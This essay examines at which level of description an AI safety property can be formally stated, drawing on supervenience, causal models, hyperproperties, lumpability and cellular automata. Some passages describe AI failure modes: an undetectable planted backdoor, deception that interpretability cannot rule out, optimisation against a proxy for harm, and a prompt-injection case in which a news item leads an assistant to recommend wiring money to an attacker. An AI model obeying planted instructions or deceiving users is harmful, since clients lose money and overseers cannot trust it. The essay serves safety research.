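# The level of description at which an AI safety property can be formally stated

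## What it means to state a safety property at a level of description

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine meets a written requirement. Engineers use it for aircraft controllers and medical devices, and some researchers hope to extend it to AI, so that a developer could prove in advance that a system will not harm or deceive people. Such a proof needs a *safety property*, a condition that the system's behaviour must always meet. Someone has to write that condition in a formal language whose symbols refer to particular things. A language with symbols for the numbers inside a neural network can express different conditions from one with symbols for messages or people. Choosing a language therefore involves choosing a *level of description*, which is the choice of which variables to track and which differences to ignore.

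*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the engineering work into specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. Choosing the level of description is part of specification, but it largely determines how hard verification will be.

### One request at four levels

Suppose a regulator asks a company to prove that its AI assistant will not harm the user. The assistant is a large language model, a neural network that produces text, and it can call tools such as a payment service or a booking system.

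A safety property can be stated in terms of the network's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Together with an input, the weights fix the probability of every possible next token (a fragment of text). A property at this level might be that, for every input in a certain set, the probability of a certain token stays below one in a million. This language is exact and covers everything the network computes, but it has no terms for users or injuries. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk to AI safety researchers, the software developer Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that even statements about the network itself are hard to prove, because a small model of a few billion parameters is already far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the machine's rounded numbers as real numbers would simplify the proof, but the conclusion would no longer apply to the machine.

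The next level up consists of messages and tool calls. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) gives a rule for a finance application that forbids the system from processing any transaction above $10,000 without human authorization. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on planning for agents, represents a run as a list of tool calls with their arguments and results. One of its sample rules requires every call that cancels a reservation to follow an earlier call that looked up the same reservation. A computer can check such rules as the calls arrive. The rules block particular routes to harm, but they can't be used to determine whether a permitted payment ruins the user. Similarly, the message "take two tablets" is the same whether or not the reader has a bad liver, so a rule about the message alone can't separate the safe case from the harmful one.

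A third version is stated in terms of the user's beliefs and health: no message leaves her with a false belief about her medicine or with worse health than she would otherwise have had. This is closest to what the regulator meant. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice and concludes that a robust formal version of this requirement would need a very detailed model of the world, because the harm may depend on many facts in complicated ways. It adds that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about edge cases.

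The widest description includes society. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions. At this level, a safety property can cover effects that don't appear in any single conversation. If an assistant gives a million savers the same mild warning about a bank, each message may be acceptable even if together they cause a bank run. But a description that keeps only totals and averages omits the individual user whom the request was about.

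### States, maps and what fixes what

A *state* is a full description of a system at one moment, in the terms of the chosen level. A *course of events*, which computer scientists call a run or a trace, is a sequence of states. A *predicate* is a condition that is true or false of a state or course of events, such as "someone has been harmed". A *specification* combines predicates into a formal statement of what the system may and may not do. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) deliberately leave the inner structure of a state open, so the same mathematics applies equally to states that describe weights, messages or nations.

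*Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List, 2022) treats a level either as a way of sorting possibilities into groups, whose members count as the same, or as a language with its own vocabulary and sentences. In the first case, the sorting rule is a *coarse-graining*, which sends each micro-state, the finer description, to the macro-state it belongs to. In either case, one level is higher than another if a map runs from the lower-level possibilities to the higher-level ones and reaches all of them. The higher-level facts then *supervene* on the lower-level facts, meaning they cannot differ unless the lower-level facts differ too. Usually many lower-level possibilities map to the same higher-level one, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. List (2019), in *Levels*, gives the example of a word processor, which is easier to understand as software than as electrons flowing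 through microchips. Many arrangements of electrons amount to the same open document.

Levels need not fall into a single order from lower to higher. List observes that biology and geology may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other. The four versions of the regulator's request do not fall into a single order either. The user's health does not supervene on the weights, since identical weights serve a user who is allergic to penicillin and one who is not. The messages do not supervene on the weights either, because they depend on what the user typed. If harm supervenes on anything physical, it supervenes on the network, the user and their surroundings together. A proof about the network alone therefore leaves out part of what makes the property true or false.

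If harm is partly a matter of value, two people may agree on every descriptive fact about a conversation and still disagree over whether it left the user worse off. List models this by pairing each descriptive world with a rule that selects which worlds are permissible. Logic alone does not single out one rule, so a specification of harm has to adopt one. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have people choose it through collective deliberation.

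### Expressing, telling and predicting

People who ask for proof of a safety property usually conflate three demands: that someone can express the property, that someone can tell whether it holds, and that laws at the property's own level of description are enough to predict it.

Given supervenience, there is a set of all the micro-states that the map sends to a macro-state in which someone has been harmed. In a sense, that set is the property. But stating the property at the lower level requires a sentence that picks out the set, and List uses a counting argument to show that such a sentence may not exist. An ordinary language has only as many sentences as there are whole numbers. If there are infinitely many possible lower-level worlds, there are more sets of those worlds than whole numbers, so almost all of the sets have no sentence that picks them out. Supervenience doesn't guarantee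 that the set for harm is one of the exceptions.

The argument concerns collections in general and may not apply to the ones people care about, which are hardly a random sample. The philosophers Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz have proved that supervenience does guarantee a translation under two conditions, though List replies that one of the conditions comes close to assuming the connecting laws in advance. A digital computer has finitely many states, so every collection of its states can be described by listing its members. The difficulty in that case is that no one could write the list down.

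A safety property can be clearly defined and still be hard to check. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on hidden triggers, or backdoors, that someone can plant in a network so that finding them without the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher. Whether the network contains a backdoor is a definite fact, but no feasible test will reveal it. Deception poses a similar problem. Studying a network's internal processes may expose deceptive behaviour, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges, but it does not certify that there is none. Requiring only that the assistant never give advice it "believes" to be harmful does not help much either, because a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network.

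Prediction can fail even where the other two demands succeed. Suppose a level of description has two states for each user, "well" and "harmed", and a doctor can always tell which applies. Two users who are well receive the same message, a recipe containing peanuts, and one of them is allergic. Their situations were identical at this level, yet only one of them is harmed, so no one could have predicted the outcome from a law stated in terms of "well", "harmed" and the message. More generally, List says that determinism and chance are relative to a level, so a system may be deterministic in its details and indeterministic in coarser terms, or the reverse. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield says that the detailed and coarse dynamics *mesh* when they agree; the corresponding condition for chance processes is *lumpability*. A proof about the future must either work at a level where something like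 this holds or use a finer level for its predictions.

### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that an assistant made someone worse off normally means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The standard tool for such comparisons is the *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that give the value each variable would take if something outside the model set the others.

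*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) illustrates a causal model with a forest fire. The variables L (lightning), M (an arsonist's lit match) and F (the fire) each take the value 1 or 0. Factors outside the model determine L and M. If either source is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it is F = min(L, M). The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a computer program, so starting a fire some other way does not make lightning strike.

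An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. To work out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for M with M = 0 and leave the other equations alone. Suppose lightning struck and the arsonist dropped the match. After the intervention, the forest still burns under the "max" equation but survives under the "min" equation. The observed facts are the same under both equations (L = 1, M = 1, F = 1), so we cannot tell from a record of events alone what difference the match made.

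The example also shows a weakness in the simplest test of causation, which courts call the but-for test. Under this test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without it. With the "max" equation, neither the match nor the lightning passes, so by this test the fire has no cause. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repair the test by applying it under certain contingencies. If L is held at 0, for example, the fire depends on the match. They have to restrict which contingencies count, because otherwise a stone that arrives after another has already shattered the bottle would count as a cause of the shattering.

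A causal model makes the level of description explicit because the modeller has to choose its variables. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that no choice of variables need be objectively right, but that once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct. Asked what caused a car crash, a traffic engineer may name the road design, a sociologist the nearby pub and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and each can build a model that supports their answer. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a model of lung cancer without a variable for smoking can never show smoking to be a cause. Similarly, a model of an assistant whose variables stop at tool calls can never show that its advice made anyone ill.

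### Properties of one run and properties of many

Computer scientists classify requirements by how much behaviour one has to see to judge them. A system satisfies a *trace property* if each of its runs, judged separately, satisfies it. One example, from Clarkson and Schneider, is a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. This is a safety property in the narrow technical sense because every run that breaks the rule does so at a definite point, and nothing later can undo the breach. The $10,000 rule is of the same kind, so a monitor can stop the offending payment as it happens.

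*Liveness* properties require that something good eventually happens. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) includes one for AI agents, which requires that every user request is eventually followed by a response. No finite record can show a violation, since the response might still come. Every trace property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually", can express many properties of both kinds.

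Some requirements apply to a system's whole set of runs rather than to each run separately. One example is "The mean response time over all runs is under a second", since a single slow run does not determine whether it holds. Secrecy is another, because whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the output would have been in a run with a different secret. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements *hyperproperties*. Formally, a trace property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each of them a set of runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, includes information flow, knowledge and robustness in this class.

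Harm and deception probably belong there as well. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) defines both knowledge and counterfactuals. An agent knows something at a given moment if it is true on every run that has looked the same to that agent so far. A counterfactual holds if the outcome occurs on a closest run in which the supposition is true. The paper compares two hiring systems that have exactly the same possible runs but differ in whether a rejected applicant sees afterwards what the recruiter wanted. Only in the system that reveals this can the applicant know which change would have brought an offer. Any definition of deception that mentions what a user could know, and any definition of harm that mentions how she would otherwise have fared, will likewise depend on runs other than the one that took place.

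If a safety property is a hyperproperty, the transcript of a single conversation may not be enough to show whether it holds, and a proof about a simplified model may not carry over to the actual assistant. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them, so an observer learns nothing certain from the output. If the system is narrowed so that it always outputs the secret bit, it still does only what was permitted before, but it now reveals the secret. A trace property always survives such narrowing, but a hyperproperty may not, and an actual assistant is typically a narrowing of the looser model that was analysed.

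Hyperproperties also take more computation to check. For systems with finitely many states, a computer can in principle decide the hyperproperties that Finkbeiner surveys, but each switch in the formula between "for every run" and "there is a run" adds another exponential to the computation required. Checking is easier when a fixed number of runs is always enough to expose a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that one can then run that many copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the combination.

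The boundary also depends on the level of description. If the state includes a variable for the user's beliefs, "she never comes to believe a falsehood about her medicine" becomes a condition on single runs, and a monitor with access to that variable could check it. The difficulty is then in modeling how messages change beliefs.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its grades

The most explicit plan for combining these pieces is the guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The world model is needed to state the third and fourth versions of the regulator's request, because without it one can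 only constrain how outputs relate to inputs, not the outcomes.

The framework ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The paper calls these ranks levels, but *grades* is less confusing because they are not levels of description.

| Grade | Form of the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges goes by intuition and preference |
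| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited, fairly tractable properties |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | A composite of parts that AI writes and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, at substantial effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

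A hand-written rule about weights and one about payments can both have grade 3, though they describe different things. A full formal definition of harm would have grade 6. Grade 4 is a compromise in which a network learns to recognise harm from examples, so no one has to define it, but the proof is then only as reliable as the network's judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the stand-in.

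Hatfield-Dodds separates four things that people tend to merge when they talk about "proving safety": the property people want, the specification that describes what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. Each gap between them is a separate difficulty. He objects that the framework has "just moved" the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply, but explicit assumptions can still be false, and small errors add up. In their illustration, if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is about 37 per cent for a thousand steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step.

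The width of the gaps depends heavily on the level of description. Dalrymple and colleagues list a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early targets. Hatfield-Dodds takes a related proposal to require proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and judges that this would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The machine is the same, but the first condition concerns which sequences it may produce, while the second concerns what those sequences do in a body. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for building ethical rules into AI development, states that training can make a bad behaviour rare, whereas a formal rule can exclude it within the modelled system. It adds that whether anyone can obtain that guarantee depends on the abstraction, the model and the method of verification.

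Proving even simple properties of software has taken highly specialised labour, but Dalrymple and colleagues think AI systems may be able to automate much of it. As AI takes over more of that work, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove.

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, illustrate this with an invented but realistic case. An assistant at a financial firm summarises news for client managers and drafts their emails. An attacker plants an instruction in a news item, the assistant writes a recommendation to wire money to the attacker's account, and a busy manager sends it on. The logs recorded everything, and the assistant used only the tool it was supposed to use. They argue that the firm lacked one rule: news sources may inform a summary but may not give rise to advice that the user act. In their view, the rule was expressible and enforceable, but nobody had written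 it down. This slightly understates the difficulty of expressing and enforcing it. Software can track whether a message came from a news feed, but whether a sentence amounts to advice to act depends on what it means to a reader, and someone still has to define such sentences in terms a machine can check.

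## How to test whether a level has its own laws

Anyone can choose a level of description by naming some variables, but only some choices produce variables that predict their own future. A *lawful level* is one whose variables suffice for that, exactly or within a stated error, over a stated range of conditions. The test for a lawful level has three steps:

1. Fix the micro-dynamics, meaning the rule by which the finer states change, and the length of one time step.
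2. Fix the grouping of micro-states into macro-states.
3. Take each group in turn and check whether all its members move to the same groups.

If two members of a group go different ways, the macro-state omits something that matters to its own future.

### When nothing is left to chance

A twelve-hour clock that shows hours and minutes has 720 micro-states, and every minute it moves to the next one. If we group the states by hour, the grouping fails, because 3:10 moves to 3:11 and stays in its group while 3:59 moves to 4:00 and leaves, so the current hour doesn't determine the next one. If we group the states by whether the minute is odd or even, the grouping passes, because odd minutes always move to even ones and even minutes to odd ones. The result also depends on the time step. If we read the clock only once an hour, grouping by hour passes, because every state in hour 3 moves to hour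 4.

Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, gives the general condition. Let T be the function that sends each micro-state to its successor, and let the macro-states be groups C₁, C₂ and so on, which cover all the micro-states without overlapping. The two levels mesh if, for every group Cᵢ, there is a group Cⱼ such that

T(Cᵢ) ⊆ Cⱼ.

(Butterfield writes an equals sign, but containment is enough to fix the next macro-state.) Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, express the same idea as an equation. If π is the coarse-graining, there must be a law ψ, which mentions only macro-states, such that for every micro-state s

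π(T(s)) = ψ(π(s)).

The left side evolves the system and then coarse-grains it, while the right side coarse-grains first and then evolves the coarse description. Atay and colleagues reserve the word "level" for descriptions that have such a law, at least approximately.

It is easy to find a grouping that passes the test if it doesn't matter what the level describes. Putting every state in a single group always passes. Grouping states by quantities that never change, such as the energy of an isolated system, also always passes, but the only law at that level is that those quantities stay constant. A safety property needs a grouping that passes and also separates the states where the predicate is true from those where it is false, and a grouping may well do one without the other.

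Even physics rarely meets the condition in its strict form. Butterfield counts the standard equations for fluids, gases and diffusion as meshing dynamics, but only with some allowances. The meshing may last for a limited time, or hold for all but a small class of micro-states. The coarse-graining may be more complicated than sorting states into groups, and the derivation may require an idealisation such as infinitely many particles. These allowances matter little in the physics of gases, because nobody is steering the molecules towards the exceptions, but they are a bigger problem for a safety proof, because an attacker may search for the small class of states that the proof leaves out.

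A failure of meshing can also be harmless. Butterfield's example is the pilot-wave theory, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every particle has a definite position and moves deterministically. Someone who knows only the quantum state cannot predict the outcome of an individual measurement. The theory explains why and yields the usual quantum probabilities, so the coarser level still has a probabilistic law, though not a deterministic one.

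### When chance is involved

A *Markov chain* is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Here the third step of the test compares probabilities. Write P(s, B) for the total probability of moving from micro-state s to any member of group B, so that

P(s, B) = Σ p(s, t), summed over every t in B.

The grouping is *lumpable* if, for every pair of groups A and B and any two micro-states s and s′ in A,

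P(s, B) = P(s′, B).

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that the grouped process is itself a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if this condition holds, as stated in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026). If the condition fails, there is some starting distribution for which earlier macro-states help predict what comes next even when the present macro-state is known.

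Chakraborty illustrates the theorem with the Ehrenfest urn. N numbered balls are split between two urns, and at each step someone picks a ball at random and moves it to the other urn. A full description says where every ball is, which gives 2ᴺ micro-states. These can be grouped by k, the number of balls in the first urn. From any micro-state with k balls there, the chance of dropping to k − 1 is k/N and the chance of rising to k + 1 is (N − k)/N. Neither chance depends on which balls are in the first urn, because the rule is the same for every ball, so the grouping passes the test.

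The urn also shows how much detail a level can leave out and still have its own laws. In the long run, specifying the micro-state of 100 balls takes 100 bits, while the count carries only about 4.4 bits. The remaining information does not help predict the count's future once its current value is known.

The detail that a level leaves out may still be relevant to other questions. In another of Chakraborty's examples, four states form two groups, and every state has a 0.5 chance of moving to the other group. To anyone who sees only the groups, the process looks the same forwards and backwards. Yet inside the first group, the chain moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.4 and never directly back. The information at one level can therefore be enough to predict that level perfectly, but not enough to detect a pattern that someone wanted to forbid.

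### An assistant and its user in five states

In this example, an assistant sends a user messages about her medicine. At each step she is informed, misinformed or permanently harmed. While she is unharmed, the description also records whether the last message was short or long. Each row below gives invented probabilities of moving from one state to each of the others.

| From | Informed, short | Informed, long | Misinformed, short | Misinformed, long | Harmed |
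|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, short | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Informed, long | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Misinformed, short | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Misinformed, long | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We test the grouping informed/misinformed/harmed by adding up each row's entries within each group. An informed user stays informed with probability 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 after a short message and 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90 after a long one. She becomes misinformed with probability 0.09 and harmed with probability 0.01 in both cases. The two misinformed rows also agree, with totals of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 for the three groups. The grouping passes because the rows within each group have the same totals, and its law is the smaller table of those totals.

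| From | Informed | Misinformed | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Misinformed | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A long message makes another long one more likely, but message length never changes the totals, so we can leave it out of the three-group level.

Merging "informed" and "misinformed" into a single group, "unharmed", produces a grouping (unharmed/harmed) that fails the test. Users in the "unharmed" group have different chances of moving to "harmed", 0.01 if they are informed and 0.20 if they are misinformed.

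The failure matters as soon as someone states a safety property. Suppose a regulator requires that the risk of harm within two steps be at most 5 per cent from any unharmed state. An informed user may be harmed at once, or stay informed and then be harmed, or become misinformed and then be harmed:

0.01 + (0.90 × 0.01) + (0.09 × 0.20) = 0.037.

For a misinformed user the same reasoning gives

0.20 + (0.10 × 0.01) + (0.70 × 0.20) = 0.341.

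With three groups, the assistant fails the requirement because the risk is within 5 per cent for informed users but not for misinformed users. With two groups, "unharmed" users have no single risk. The figure is 3.7 per cent for those who are informed and 34.1 per cent for those who are misinformed, and the two-group description does not distinguish them. Taking an average does not solve this, because the average depends on the mix of users. If a share q of unharmed users are misinformed, the average risk is 0.037 + 0.304q, which stays within 5 per cent only while q is below about 4.3 per cent. A developer could therefore pass or fail the same assistant by choosing different test users.

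The mix of informed and misinformed users also changes over time. If all users start out informed, those who are still unharmed face a risk of 1.0 per cent at the first step, 2.7 per cent at the second and 3.8 per cent at the third. The risk rises towards 6.2 per cent as the misinformed share approaches 27 per cent. If we recorded only "unharmed" and "harmed", an unharmed user's risk would depend on how long they had been talking to the assistant, even though their recorded state had not changed.

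The one exception is when the misinformed share starts at its long-run value of about 27 per cent, because it then stays there and the risk is 6.2 per cent at every step. The two-group description has a law for that starting mix only, which is called *weak lumpability*. The Kemeny–Snell condition is *strong lumpability*, which holds for any starting mix. A safety proof normally needs strong lumpability because a developer does not control the starting mix.

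### Levels that use their own past

Lumpability is sometimes too strict a test because it allows a prediction to use only the present macro-state. Grouping a ball's states by position fails this test, for example, because two balls at the same point may be moving at different speeds and so have different next positions. But two successive positions are enough to calculate the speed, so a record of positions can predict later ones.

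In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) define three kinds of closure that allow a level to have its own laws. Their example is a computer running the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, not on how individual electrons behave. They want to know when other systems have a level that is similarly independent of the details beneath it.

Let X be the detailed process and Z the coarse one. Z is *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the past of X does:

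I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another.

The other two kinds depend on the *ε-machine* (epsilon-machine), the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its entire past does. It groups past histories into *causal states*, with two histories in the same state whenever they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The machine consists of these states and the probabilities of moving between them. The ε-machine for Z is built from the histories of Z. Sorting the detailed histories of X by what they imply for the future of Z produces what Rosas and colleagues call the υ-machine (upsilon-machine). Z is *causally closed* if the two machines match state for state, which means that every distinction that matters to the future of Z is visible in Z.

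In the five-state example, grouping the states into informed, misinformed and harmed gives two machines with the same three states. Grouping them into unharmed and harmed gives machines that do not match. The υ-machine still needs three states because the detailed history shows whether the user is misinformed, while the coarse history shows only how long she has been unharmed.

Z is *computationally closed* if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of X. A scientist can then obtain the theory of the coarse level by simplifying that of the detailed level, without starting again from data.

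Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure and causal closure are equivalent. If Z depends only on the present state of X, both imply computational closure. Computational closure does not imply the other two, because a coarse machine can be compatible with the detailed one and still omit distinctions relevant to Z's future. They also prove that a detailed process has informationally closed levels if and only if its causal states can be strongly lumped. Weak lumping is enough for computational closure, but it can fail if the starting distribution changes. The Kemeny–Snell condition therefore still applies in this more general setting, but to classes of histories instead of single states.

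Atay and colleagues use a one-step version of informational closure, which requires that once the present macro-state is known, knowing the present micro-state does not improve the prediction of the next macro-state. They show that this condition is sufficient but not necessary for the coarse process to be a Markov chain. The user population with 27 per cent misinformed, for example, gives a Markov chain without informational closure. Its history does not change the forecast of 6.2 per cent, but learning that a particular user is misinformed raises the forecast for her to 20 per cent.

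Two of the cautions in *Software in the natural world* matter for safety. First, pure noise is informationally closed, because nothing predicts it and so no other information improves on its own past. Second, causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if someone fully observes the detailed process, and nobody fully observes a user's health and beliefs. Closure found in conversation data would therefore be good evidence that the level predicts itself under present conditions, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the developer changed the assistant.

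### How rare lawful groupings are

*Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (Geiger, 2022) reports that, for any given nontrivial grouping of states, the lumpable chains form a set of measure zero among all chains. (The trivial groupings put every state in one group or each state in its own.) In the five-state example, lumpability requires the risk of harm after a short message to equal the risk after a long one exactly. If the first were 0.0100 and the second 0.0101, the grouping would fail. If the probabilities were picked at random, the chance of exact equality would be zero. Trying other nontrivial groupings does not help, because a finite chain has only finitely many of them, and a finite union of sets of measure zero still has measure zero.

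Familiar vocabulary is therefore no reason to assume that a level has its own laws. "Informed" and "harmed" are ordinary words, but the sums in a real transition table may still disagree.

Real systems can have lawful levels despite the theorem, because nobody draws them at random. The Ehrenfest urn passes the test because its rule treats all balls alike. Engineers build computers so that small differences in voltage do not affect whether a circuit registers 0 or 1. The theorem also applies only to exact equality. Chains whose totals differ by less than 0.001 form a thin slab of positive volume around the exact ones. Approximate agreement may be good enough if someone can bound the resulting error, which the next section discusses. Still, given the theorem, anyone who claims an exactly lawful level should be able to name the symmetry, design or other mechanism that makes the totals agree.

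### What cellular automata show

Cellular automata are simple enough that researchers have run the test on an entire family of them. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every tick, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new value, 0 or 1, to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules quickly settle into a fixed pattern, while others keep producing patterns that look random.

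Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and ran the rule for N ticks, to see how the contents of each block depend on that block and its two neighbours. Then they searched for a projection P that replaces each block with a simpler symbol. Let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) be the contents of the middle block after N ticks. The projection works if there is a rule g such that, for all blocks,

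P(f(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)).

This is the meshing condition again, with a time step N times as long. They accepted only exact solutions and excluded the projection that gives every block the same symbol.

Rule 184 is a toy model of single-lane traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and counted the cars in each pair. These counts follow their own laws, and the three possible values correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

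Rule 146 is more surprising, because its patterns look random. If we replace each block of three cells with a 1 when all three are 1, and with a 0 otherwise, the coarse pattern follows rule 128, under which regions of 1s shrink from their edges. Replacing a block with another that has the same coarse symbol can alter the detailed pattern over an ever wider area, but the coarse pattern stays the same. A coarse law can therefore hold even when small differences in detail have large and lasting effects.

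One bad pair of states is enough to refute a proposed grouping, but showing that no grouping works is much harder. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants under swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They did not know whether the obstacle was limited computing power or something deeper. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later extended the search for coarse-grainings between elementary rules from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. At seven cells there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible projections onto 0 and 1, so they used a method that abandons a partly specified projection as soon as it breaks the condition. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but had no way to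 prove that the list was complete.

Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld still coarse-grained it in two ways. One removes only distinctions that make no difference to the long-run behaviour. It reduces the 64 possible six-cell blocks to 63 symbols and eliminates 1,131 of the 4,096 possible twelve-cell blocks. The resulting description is as hard to predict as the original.

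The other uses the fact that rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only if it was there at the start. If we write 1 for that block and 0 for every other block of five, the coarse pattern follows rule 0, which turns everything to 0 after one tick and keeps it there. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this trivial, and it is trivial as a description of rule 110, but less so as a safety property. If 01010 were the dangerous pattern, this would prove that it never arises unless it was there at the start, even though nobody can predict rule 110's behaviour in general. To be provable, a predicate needs a grouping that separates the bad states from the others and follows a law, but that law can be trivial.

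Such a grouping may not exist for the predicate one cares about. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which projections are valid, and observers can choose only among those. They also conjecture that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. Much of their numerical evidence concerns reductions to rule 0, although they found a similar trend after excluding the most lopsided projections. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that some grouping has its own laws, and that grouping may not distinguish the harmed from the unharmed.

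The experiments also help in judging how much weight to give the measure-zero theorem. With blocks of two cells and two output symbols, about a third of the elementary rules passed. Israeli and Goldenfeld also generated random automata with four symbols, the same as the number of states a two-cell block can take, and about one in 16 million passed. They attribute the difference to structure, because a very short rule generates the table for a block even when the table is long. Systems that come from simple local rules are thus far more likely to have lawful levels than random ones are. It is unclear whether an assistant and its users resemble such rule-based systems, since no short rule is known to generate their behaviour.

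### Causal emergence as a rival criterion

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, looks for the levels at which causes and effects are most tightly linked. One form of his score combines *determinism*, which is high if each state has few possible successors, with *specificity*, which is high if different states lead to different successors. For a level with n states, determinism plus specificity minus 1 equals

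[H(effect) − H(effect given cause)] / log₂ n,

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Hoel calculates this as if someone set the system to each of its states equally often. A coarse level can score higher than a detailed one because grouping can average out noise. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the calculation to every grouping of a small system (4,140 of them for eight states), on the assumption that all the transition probabilities are known.

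However, a high score doesn't mean that a level's current state is enough to predict its next one. In the example of the assistant, the five micro-states score about 0.45, the three lawful groups about 0.63, and the grouping unharmed/harmed about 0.75, if we average over the unharmed states with equal weights. This last grouping scores highest even though it fails the test, because the average hides the difference between a risk of 1 per cent and a risk of 20 per cent. Hoel discards groupings that are dynamically inconsistent with the level below before he compares scores, which should remove a case like this one. But then the check on the dynamics protects the user, and the score only ranks the levels that pass it.

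### Fodor, Papineau and selection

The special sciences, such as economics and psychology, seem to have found lawful levels without running any of these tests. In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that such sciences have laws of their own. According to Butterfield, Fodor's best-known example was money. Coins, banknotes and bank records have almost nothing in common physically, so money is not a category in physics and there are no physical laws about it. Fodor concluded that laws about money belong to economics and are still good laws.

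David Papineau objected in 2010 that this picture assumes, without justification, that the physical and economic levels mesh. Different physical laws govern each form of money, so an economic law can hold only if all those physical processes end in states that economics also classes together. Fodor's diagram shows them doing so, but he does not explain why they should. The need for an explanation grows as the physical forms become more varied.

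Butterfield thinks Papineau is right about this, but does not consider physical variety a problem in itself. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, he argues that one can derive a high-level law from physics even if the definition of "money" is a long list joined by "or", though the length makes the derivation tedious. If meshing fails, there is no exact law of that form to derive.

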